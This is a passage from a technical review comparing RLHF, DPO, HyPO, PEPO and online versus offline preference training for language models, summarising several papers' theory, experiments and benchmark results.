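RLHF's theoretical advantage can also be small. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.05, a common setting, the limit on the KL is 40. A policy that always promises a refund has a KL of 3.91, so in the three-reply example the limit excludes no policy and C_local equals C_global. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C_local can grow exponentially with the KL, but assume it is reasonably small. Their separation between RLHF and DPO also depends on bounded scores. A reward model that could give the third reply an unlimited score would make RLHF fail in the same way, but engineers routinely clip or normalise scores, and DPO's implied rewards have no equivalent safeguard.

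### Adding the penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues then added the missing penalty to DPO and called the method HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on pairs from the fixed dataset. It also samples answers from the current policy to estimate the reverse KL, which it penalises. The sampled answers receive no labels or scores, so any benefit has to come from limiting the policy's drift.

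They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO's win rate was 46.4% against DPO's 42.2% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 50.5% against 44.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The gain in the smaller model is uncertain because results varied by about 2.5 points between the three runs. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 27.1 against DPO's 44.9 in the smaller model and 49.0 against 69.0 in the larger. In general chat, DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

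HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarisation, so controlling the KL doesn't seem to explain all of RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

A method can also relax the coverage requirement without sampling during training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF and DPO both go wrong by treating the estimated reward as exact, which leads them to favour answers whose estimates happen to be too high. Their method, PEPO, splits a fixed dataset into parts and trains a policy on each with a variant of DPO. It then rescales the policies to a common level on the answers in the data, and gives each answer the lowest value that any of the rescaled policies assigns it.

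Suppose one part of the data led to the first policy in the table and another part led to the second. After rescaling, they agree on A and B but differ enormously on C. Taking the lower value for each reply recovers the first policy. For finite sets of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues proved that PEPO can compete with any policy that the data cover, even if the data cover other policies badly. PEPO also outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The protection depends on disagreement between the policies, so it would fail if every part of the data led to the same mistake.

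Counting coverage answer by answer also leaves out generalisation. Suppose a reply's quality depends only on how many useful steps it offers. B offers none, A offers one and a fourth reply offers two. Comparing A with B then shows that the fourth reply is better still, although no labeller has seen it.

Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 answers described by 16 shared features, using comparisons among only the first 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely, although no comparison included it. The preferred answers in the dataset became less likely, which can be a good sign if the probability moves to better answers. In another simulation, each of 500 answers had its own parameter, so comparisons between some answers carried no information about the rest. DPO then raised the average probability of answers outside the data, regardless of their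 quality.

### Better data in every round

HyPO uses its samples only to measure drift, whereas online DPO also collects preference labels for them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that labelling the policy's own samples can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, because the samples become more informative as the policy improves.

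They describe each answer by a list of features and measure coverage by how much the answers vary in those features. Their constant C is large if the target policy's answers vary in some way that the sampling policy's answers hardly do. For example, a model that almost never mentions refunds will produce few pairs that show what labellers think of answers that mention them.

A first round of about C comparisons gives a rough estimate of the target. The updated policy is closer, so its answers vary more in the ways that matter for estimating the target, and C is smaller for the next round. Each round shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

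Let ε be the distance between the learned parameters and the target parameters. With fixed data from the starting model, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as C/ε² in the worst case. With on-policy data, the part that depends on coverage grows as C·ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, these terms are 10,000C and 4.6C. Both omit constants, so they show how the requirements grow and don't estimate how many labels to buy.

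The second figure also omits a term that does not depend on coverage. The full on-policy total is the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε), where R limits how far the target can be from the starting model. If C is 1,000 and R is 5, fixed data require 10 million comparisons and on-policy data require 250,000. This is a 40-fold reduction, compared with about 2,000-fold if only the coverage terms are counted. If C is small, on-policy data reduce the number of comparisons little. Both approaches also require about C comparisons before the model learns much, because the first answers come from the starting model either way.

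The theorem assumes that labels always follow the true preferences and that the model can represent the target policy. Kim and colleagues also found that not all the answers need to come from the current policy. In another of their algorithms, half the samples come from a distribution designed beforehand to vary as widely as possible in the relevant features. This algorithm needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on C, which suggests that how informative the answers are matters more than which policy generates them.

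In their summarisation experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model went through five rounds of DPO, each on new answers, with a larger reward model supplying the labels. For comparison, they trained the same model for five passes over the first round's answers. The on-policy model kept improving, whereas the other levelled off early and then got worse. But the on-policy model saw five times as many different labelled pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of sampling from the current policy.

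The difference was smaller in general chat, where they trained Llama 3 8B and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a correction for answer length. The starting model scored 32.0%. Training raised this to 41.3% with three passes over fixed answers and to 45.4% with three on-policy rounds. The model trained on fixed answers did slightly better on ARC and TruthfulQA, two of the standard benchmarks they used to check for lost abilities.

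The size of the theoretical advantage also depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues require the whole learned distribution to match the target. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, requires only that the learned reward rank the best answer first. By this measure, the total loss from greedy online training, in which the model samples from its current policy without deliberate exploration, stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. But offline RLHF also does well, since the number of comparisons it needs grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is now the expected loss in reward.

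This goal is easier because a majority vote almost certainly identifies the preferred answer long before it gives a precise estimate of how often labellers prefer it. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time. The probability that the majority favours B is 4.9% after 11 comparisons and about 0.02% after 51, but even after 51 the estimate of the 73% figure has a standard error of about six percentage points.

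Kang assumes that the best answer always leads the others by some minimum margin, which gives the vote a clear winner. The constant in front of the logarithm can also be very large if the reference policy rarely writes informative answers. Getting the top rank right is enough for a system that generates several answers and picks the best, but an assistant that samples a single reply draws it from the whole distribution. Kim and colleagues' measure is therefore closer to ordinary use.

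### What sampling cannot add

Kim and colleagues' algorithm receives new, correct labels in every round, but in standard RLHF the only human labels are those on the reward model's original training pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, object that on-policy samples can't contain any new information about human preferences in this case. They appeal to the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the policy.

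They also proved that RLHF and offline training reach the same optimum if reward models and policies are equally expressive, meaning that every reward function the reward model can represent is the implied reward of some policy, and the reward model can represent every policy's implied reward. The theorem holds for any amount of data and any coverage, but it assumes exact optimisation. The version with a reference policy also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policies.

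This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, which assumes a bounded reward model for RLHF but places no bound on DPO's implied rewards. In the three-reply example, a reward model as unconstrained as the policy could give C any score without changing its loss on comparisons between A and B. RLHF could then reach either policy, as DPO could.

Swamy and colleagues next tested whether the two routes give equal results in practice. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same Pythia checkpoint on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For online training, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair for DPO. The loss and all training settings were the same as in offline training.

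With GPT-4o as the judge, online training beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed about the same with less human data. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same human labels.

Tang and colleagues had attributed such gains to on-policy sampling itself, but Swamy and colleagues looked for a mechanism. Their online and offline methods used the same KL regularisation, so a lack of it offline can't explain the whole gap between them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information.

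Swamy and colleagues also replaced the human comparisons, which included summaries from many models, with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. With these pairs, online training from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO. They expected this, because the online round only relabelled samples from the same model. The result also suggests that answer shift contributed to the gap in the main experiment, where the fixed pairs came from other models. But answer shift can't be the only cause, since a round of online training on top of the offline DPO model still helped.

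### Judging an answer and writing one

On held-out comparisons, the ordinary reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by a DPO policy, although both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data. The reward model was also better at choosing the best of several new summaries. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a finished answer is often simpler than writing a good one.

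A reward model reads a whole reply and can check whether it offers to open a trace. A policy has to express the same preference one token at a time, so the right probability for an opening word depends on everything that might follow it. The formula for this dependence appears in Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. The value of a prefix is

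β · log( average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's ways of completing it )

Suppose β is 0.5 and a reply earns a reward of 1 if it offers a trace and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy completes an opening with an offer 10% of the time, that opening is worth 0.25. An opening it completes with an offer 50% of the time is worth 0.72. The reward model has to learn only the rule about traces, whereas the policy has to learn the value of each opening, which also depends on how often the reference policy follows that opening with an offer.

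Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that a reward model learns a simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training has to search among all policies. Online samples are used to turn the rule into a policy, so they can help without adding information about preferences. In support of the premise that the rule is simple, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the policy.

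If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with summaries of only two words, and an online round improved the offline model's win rate by about one percentage point at most. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would have to encode the human summary of every post, which would make writing the best answer trivial. Online training brought no improvement in this test, although the model still had room to improve, since an extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

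The first test is hard to interpret because two-word summaries also leave almost no room for errors to accumulate, so a theory based on prefix shift would predict the same result. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because its summaries had their usual length. But the reward model had no access to the human summaries of new posts, so its scores may have been inaccurate. Both results fit the generation-verification hypothesis, but they also fit the more modest claim that online training helps only where the reward model has learned something the policy has not.

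The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the right policy directly. The gap stayed roughly constant in the summarisation experiment, and Swamy and colleagues infer that closing it would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

### When RLHF, DPO or online DPO does best

Reward models and policies often differ in expressiveness. InstructGPT, for instance, combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, Shi and colleagues worked out what happens when one or both models can't represent what they are supposed to learn.

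| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, offline or online | No general winner |

RLHF does well with a limited policy because it first learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO fits the comparisons instead, and the policy that fits them best may not be the one with the highest reward. Sampling new answers doesn't necessarily fix this. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO, even with a sampling method designed to make it follow the RLHF objective, does no better than offline DPO, and both do worse than RLHF.

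With a limited reward model, RLHF optimises the wrong target, while DPO can still learn the best policy directly from the comparisons. If both models are limited but equally expressive, RLHF and offline DPO again give the same result. Online DPO can then beat both, because it trains on the current policy's answers and the model can fit those more closely at the expense of others. However, this online DPO receives correct preference labels for its new answers, which standard RLHF does not.

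They tested these predictions on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using a dataset about the safety of answers and treating an existing reward model as the true reward. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF with the true reward did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better than RLHF when they instead limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

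Shi and colleagues give a statistical version of the generation-verification argument for finite datasets. They consider answers of two tokens and a reward that depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this, and its squared error falls roughly as k·log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO also has to learn the value of the first token, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's probabilities and can involve all d features. Its squared error can't fall faster than d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the two rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

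Achieving the first rate requires searching for the features that matter, which is generally impractical when there are many features. For an efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls as the square root of 69/n. With a million comparisons, that gives 0.0083, which is higher than DPO's 0.001. The theorem shows that two-stage training can need far less data, but it doesn't guarantee this for the efficient method.

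Their experiment on limited data compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implied reward, both starting from the same GPT-2 model. They trained each on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once for general quality and once for safety. The ordinary reward model did better on both when comparisons were scarce.

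## Experiments that change only where the training answers come from

A comparison of RLHF with DPO can't isolate the effect of on-policy answers, because the two methods also differ in their loss and in how they use preference labels. A cleaner experiment keeps the loss the same and changes only the source of the answers, as Swamy and colleagues did with Reddit summaries. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this on four datasets and then tests five possible explanations for the result.

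### One loss, two sources of answers

They used a loss called IPO (identity preference optimisation). Like DPO, it compares how much the policy has raised the winning and the losing answer relative to the reference policy:

L_IPO = ( log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β) )²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logarithms widens, but the IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, their usual setting, the target gap is 5, at which the odds of the winner over the loser are about 148 times what they were under the reference policy.

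The four datasets contain human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, of helpful replies, of harmless replies, and of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models. Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels and treated it as the gold standard. A preference model reads two answers together and predicts which one wins. The gold model then relabelled every pair. In the offline method, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs. In the online method, a proxy preference model of the same size learned from those pairs and then judged new pairs that the policy wrote during training. Neither method had any other information about the gold model's preferences.

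Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide answer shift into two parts in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The initial part is the difference between the dataset's answers and the starting policy's, and the gradual part develops as training changes the policy. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy on both answers from every pair, so the fixed answers were already close to what it would write. Their comparison therefore mostly concerns the gradual part.

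They plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy, a design taken from Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation. The opponent was a fixed policy trained online with the gold model itself as judge. Plotting against KL allows comparisons between policies that have moved equally far, but it doesn't equalise compute, and online training uses more.

With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues plot the peaks but don't give their values. The tuning favoured offline training, since they pooled offline runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but used a single setting online.

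All the prompts came from the datasets' training portions, so the experiment tests answer shift without prompt shift. It can't separate answer shift from prefix shift, because a policy that writes new answers also writes new prefixes.

### Five explanations for the gap

Online training might do better only because it covers more kinds of answer. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, although the answers and labels were the same. The shuffled data came close to matching online training only on Chatbot Arena.

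So under this loss, it matters when the policy is trained on each pair. A probable reason is that shuffling trains the policy on some pairs before it could have generated either answer, and on others after it has stopped generating anything similar. The result also complicates Swamy and colleagues' explanation that online samples help by turning a reward model's simple rule into a policy. The policy learned less from the shuffled data even though it contained the same proxy judgements.

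Another possibility is that the fixed answers weren't good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated both answers in each pair with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. This contradicts a common theoretical prediction that the trained policy should improve on whichever policy wrote the data. They suspect the prediction fails because it assumes the data covers all possible answers.

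The IPO target shows how training on good answers can change a policy's output very little. Suppose the starting policy would produce each of two excellent replies once in a billion attempts. If training raises the preferred reply's rate to 148 in a billion and leaves the other's unchanged, the loss is zero, but the policy still produces the preferred reply only about once in seven million attempts.

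They next considered whether online training does better because the proxy is a more accurate judge. The proxy reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, while the preferences implied by an offline policy peaked at about 70%. The proxy also remained more accurate on answers from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original pairs. The proxy has an advantage in this comparison because it reads both answers together, while a policy assigns each answer a probability separately.

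Among offline runs, a policy's accuracy at classifying the preference pairs had little relation to its win rate. The online policies classified the original pairs with slightly below 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, but still wrote better answers than the offline policies. None of the policies could reliably identify which of its own answers the gold model preferred. Improving an offline policy's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore unlikely to close the gap between offline and online training.

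The loss might have been the cause, because IPO lowers the probability of losing answers as well as raising that of winning ones. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer of each pair, which they call Best-of-2. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, with Chatbot Arena again the exception. But with this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The harm from shuffling may therefore come from lowering the probability of answers at the wrong time.

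Larger policies might not need fresh answers. Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the proxy the same. On two of three datasets, the larger policies did nearly as well with shuffled online data as with online training. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training narrowed more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would close at still larger sizes. Shuffled data aren't a practical alternative to online training, because producing them requires a complete online run.

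To find fixed data that would help, Tang and colleagues then built pairs of answers from the starting policy and from the online run after 800 and 4,000 steps, and had the gold model label them. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better than pairs of a step-800 and a step-4,000 answer, even though the answers in the latter also differed clearly in quality. The original pairs, which resembled the starting policy's own answers, were hard to beat. These results favour offline data close to the starting policy, although such data become less suitable as the policy changes.

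### When the best answers are unlikely

How much fresh answers help also depends on what the reward favours. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the reward, first in a small artificial problem and then in language models.

In the artificial problem, an answer is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and each token earns a known reward. One reward function gives the highest rewards to tokens the reference policy rarely chooses, and the other gives them to roughly the tokens it chooses most often. Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the answers were by changing how many the policy generated before training on them, while keeping the size of each update the same. With larger batches, more answers are used after the policy has changed. Fresher answers led to faster learning with both reward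 functions, but stale answers did much less harm when the reward favoured what the policy already did.

They then built three language-model tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. A reward model learned the preference from labelled pairs, and PPO trained the policy on that model's scores.

| Task | Best answers | Preference data | Effect of fresher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
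| Min Length | As short as possible, unlike the reference policy's | Similar to the reference policy's answers | Faster learning and shorter answers |
| Mode Length | Average length, like the reference policy's | Similar to the reference policy's answers | Little difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible, unlike the reference policy's | Mostly much shorter than the reference policy's answers | Faster learning and shorter answers, with larger differences in proxy reward |

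The Skew Length experiment cut about 95% of answers to a randomly chosen, usually short length and left the rest as the reference policy wrote them. The reward model's training data therefore included many good answers, but the policy still had to change a great deal to produce them. Two other methods that train on the model's own samples, REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression, showed similar patterns. Both also reached a higher gold reward on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions with simulated human preferences, when they trained on more recently sampled answers.

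To see why distance matters, suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. Answers under 80 tokens are then at least three standard deviations below the average and make up about 0.13% of the total, so a fixed dataset of 1,000 answers would contain one or two. If some training lowers the average to 140, answers under 80 tokens make up 6.7% of new samples, about 50 times the original share. Each round of sampling makes the next improvement easier to find. If the best length is already 200, the first dataset contains plenty of good answers and new samples add little.

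This process needs a reward model that can recognise better answers while the policy still rarely writes them. A rule about length is easy to extend from 150 tokens to 80, but judgements of tact or honesty may be harder to extend. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the preference data should cover more than the reference policy's usual answers. They did not study how the quality of the reward model affects the result.

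The KL penalty can also limit improvement, because it discourages answers that the reference policy rarely gives. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual penalty with one that pulls towards a blend of the starting and current policies. On a test of helpfulness, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy to standard PPO's in 58.5% of comparisons, or 60.4% when the new method retained PPO's clipping, which limits each update.

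### Pushing down bad answers

Tajwar and colleagues separated using fresh answers from directly lowering the probability of bad answers, which DPO and PPO do but SFT on the preferred answers does not.

Without fresh samples, DPO did much better than this kind of SFT on Min Length and Skew Length, and about as well on Mode Length. In the artificial problem, a method that imitates the best of several samples came close to IPO when given an added term that lowered the probability of bad answers. DPO also beat SFT on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset of answers from many models.

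Training did not always shift probability from the rejected answers to the preferred ones. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm, both became less likely. In Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's answers were easier to tell apart because they came from models of different abilities, and that Mistral had enough capacity to separate them.

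They explain the advantage with two simple updates. If p is an answer's current probability, q is its target and η is the learning rate, one step changes the answer's log-probability by the following amounts, plus a constant shared by all answers:

Imitation (forward KL): η · (q − p)

Reverse KL: η · p · [ log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q) ]

Suppose the support assistant offers to open a trace 45% of the time, tells the customer to ring the courier 45% of the time, and gives some other reply 10% of the time. The target rates are 89%, 1% and 10%. One imitation step widens the gap in log-probability between the first two replies by 0.88η, while one reverse-KL step widens it by 2.02η. The logarithm in reverse KL makes its step large when a common reply should almost disappear. But if the first two replies start at 20% each and have targets of 60% and 20%, the imitation step widens the gap more, by 0.40η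 compared with 0.22η.

In the same formula, the reverse-KL change is proportional to p, so the probability of a reply that the policy almost never gives hardly changes, however good the reply is. If a reply has a probability of 0.1% and a target of 90%, an imitation step raises its probability about 100 times as fast as a reverse-KL step. But that imitation requires examples from the target policy, which developers don't have. On-policy training can still reach the target if rewarding somewhat better answers also makes the best ones more likely, as it does with length.

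On Min Length and Skew Length, DPO with fresh samples (on-policy DPO) learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO, PPO and imitation on fresh samples. On Mode Length, all the methods did about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the benefits of training on fresh answers and of making bad ones less likely add to each other, but they don't claim that on-policy DPO always beats PPO.

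### Online feedback from another model

Guo and colleagues used human judges to test training on fresh answers. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three sizes of Google's language model they used. At each training step, it generated two answers to a prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose the better one. The offline policies learned from existing human comparisons. Besides DPO and IPO, the researchers tried SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

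| Loss and task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

In a four-way comparison of summaries, people preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and RLHF with AI labels 3%, and the rest were ties. Online DPO wrote longer answers, which judges often favour, but its answers still scored higher than others of similar length. Offline DPO improved faster at first but got much worse after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

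These differences are large, but the labels changed along with the answers. When Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller judges, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO fell from 82.1% with PaLM 2-L to 46.7% with PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, according to Gemini Pro. Training on fresh answers with weak labels therefore worked less well than training on old answers with human labels. Human raters found a smaller difference, scoring online DPO with the smallest judge 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46.

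In another test, PaLM 2-S trained with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO on helpfulness 59.4% of the time. With labels from PaLM 2-L, it won 89.3% of the time. Fresh answers may therefore help even when a weaker model labels them, but much of the advantage in the main experiment probably came from PaLM 2-L's labels.

Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with a fixed reward model in place of PaLM 2-L's direct judgements. This version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the original, although both learned from fresh answers. The form of the judgement may matter too. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that an AI judge agreed with people more often when it scored answers than when it chose between two.

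Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, raise a related objection to studies of AI feedback. Developers often use a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the SFT examples and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, to judge the later answers. Sharma et al. attribute nearly all the improvement from the feedback stage to this gap between the two models. They found that SFT alone on GPT-4's answers outperformed existing pipelines with AI feedback. Guo and colleagues didn't include an SFT model trained on PaLM 2-L's answers, so their experiment can't rule out a similar explanation.

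Their test prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts. They say that they studied only shift in the answers and that shift in users' prompts remains a challenge.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Generating new answers is slow. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), online DPO took 395 minutes, including 337 for the sampling phase. A method that collected new labelled answers for only some prompts took 186 minutes. If slightly old answers work as well as new ones, developers can also generate answers in parallel with training instead of waiting for each update.

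Lanchantin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by varying how often they refreshed the training answers. The same model generated the offline answers before training began, and each task used the same source of labels in every run. Their design therefore avoids the initial answer shift and the change of judge in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
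|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

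The first two columns show accuracy on maths problems, and the last two show the quality of answers to everyday requests, as judged by GPT-4o. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

On maths, refreshing the model's answers every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step (fully online training). Each step used 64 prompts, so the answers were refreshed once every 6,400 prompts. On everyday requests, refreshing every 100 steps made training unstable, but refreshing every 5 or 10 steps did nearly as well as fully online training on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard results are less clear. Refreshing every 10 steps scored 7.4 points below fully online training with GPT-4o as judge, but only 0.7 points below with an older GPT-4 model.

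In the maths runs, online and semi-online DPO also updated the reference policy along with the answer-generating model, whereas offline DPO kept it fixed. Some of the maths improvement could therefore come from the newer reference. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in online maths training, answers became extremely short and performance fell. All the DPO runs on everyday requests used a fixed reference, so they give a cleaner comparison between offline and online training, and the difference there is larger than in maths.

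Tang and colleagues also found that answers don't have to be perfectly fresh. Performance stayed about the same when they shuffled the saved online data slightly, and dropped only when they shuffled it more. Tajwar and colleagues found less tolerance for older answers. On Min Length, PPO learned more slowly when each batch contained enough answers for four updates than when it contained enough for one.

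These results are compatible if the effect depends on how far the policy has moved since it wrote the answers, rather than on the number of steps. A low learning rate or a reward that favours familiar answers keeps this distance small for longer. The measures also differ, since Tajwar and colleagues compared progress at the same number of steps, while Lanchantin and colleagues compared the best checkpoints for everyday requests. An interval that works in one training run may therefore be too long in another.

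Reusing answers is a separate way to reduce sampling. Tajwar and colleagues made several passes over each batch before replacing it. Eight passes did not noticeably harm PPO on Min Length. For a method that imitates the best of several samples, two passes were better than one, but too many hurt because they kept pulling the policy towards older answers. Tajwar and colleagues say PPO tolerates reuse because of clipping, but that can't be the full explanation, since clipping also applied to the large batches that slowed PPO down.

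Lanchantin and colleagues tested their models on different question sets from those used in training. For example, they trained on requests to ChatGPT and tested on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The gains extended to these benchmarks, but the test questions were still everyday requests and maths problems. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether fresh answers reduce the loss in performance on unfamiliar prompts.

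### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even a policy trained on its latest answers is slightly off-policy when the sampling and training programs compute different token probabilities. The probabilities can differ because the programs perform the same calculation in a different order or round differently. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, used separate programs, sampling with vLLM and training with fairseq2.

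Small differences add up over a long answer. If the training program makes each chosen token 0.1% more likely than the sampling program does, it makes a 1,000-token answer 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. Errors in random directions partly cancel. If each token's log-probability differs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total for 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer typically differ by a factor of up to about 1.4.

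The effect of a mismatch between the training and sampling programs depends on the algorithm. DPO can use answers from any source, so a small mismatch only means that its answers come from a slightly different policy, and the results with 10-step and 100-step intervals suggest that it can tolerate this. PPO and GRPO estimate an average over the policy's own answers, so answers from a slightly different policy can bias the estimate. One correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the sampling program, usually with a cap so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.

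PPO already uses a similar ratio between the new and old policies, but that ratio may not capture the mismatch. If the training program recomputes the old probabilities itself, the ratio starts at exactly 1, however much those probabilities differ from the sampling program's. The usual proof for PPO's token-by-token correction relies on a separate estimate of each token's value, which is a further problem for GRPO because it gives every token in an answer the same estimate. For this reason, Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with a refresh at every step.

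Tang and colleagues encountered a related problem when they replayed their saved online data in the original order. The replay should have matched the original run, but hardware rounding produced differences of about 0.1% in measures such as the loss, and these differences slowly grew. The final policies still performed about equally well. However, the learning curves diverged drastically when one or two batches were missing or when the same text was split into different tokens. Such a token mismatch could also occur if a sampler passes plain text to a trainer, which then splits it again.

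## Experiments in which other models' answers work as well or better

Fresh answers made little difference in some of the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Tajwar and colleagues. In later experiments, some models learned more from other models' answers than from their own. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to Llama 3 and Zephyr. On-policy data were 3 times as effective as an existing dataset for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr.

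### Two rounds of DPO on three models

The experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences; Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned only to imitate conversations; and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Each model went through two rounds of DPO. In each round it learned either from UltraFeedback's answers or from answers it had just written to the same prompts. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs from both sources. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

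| Training answers | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
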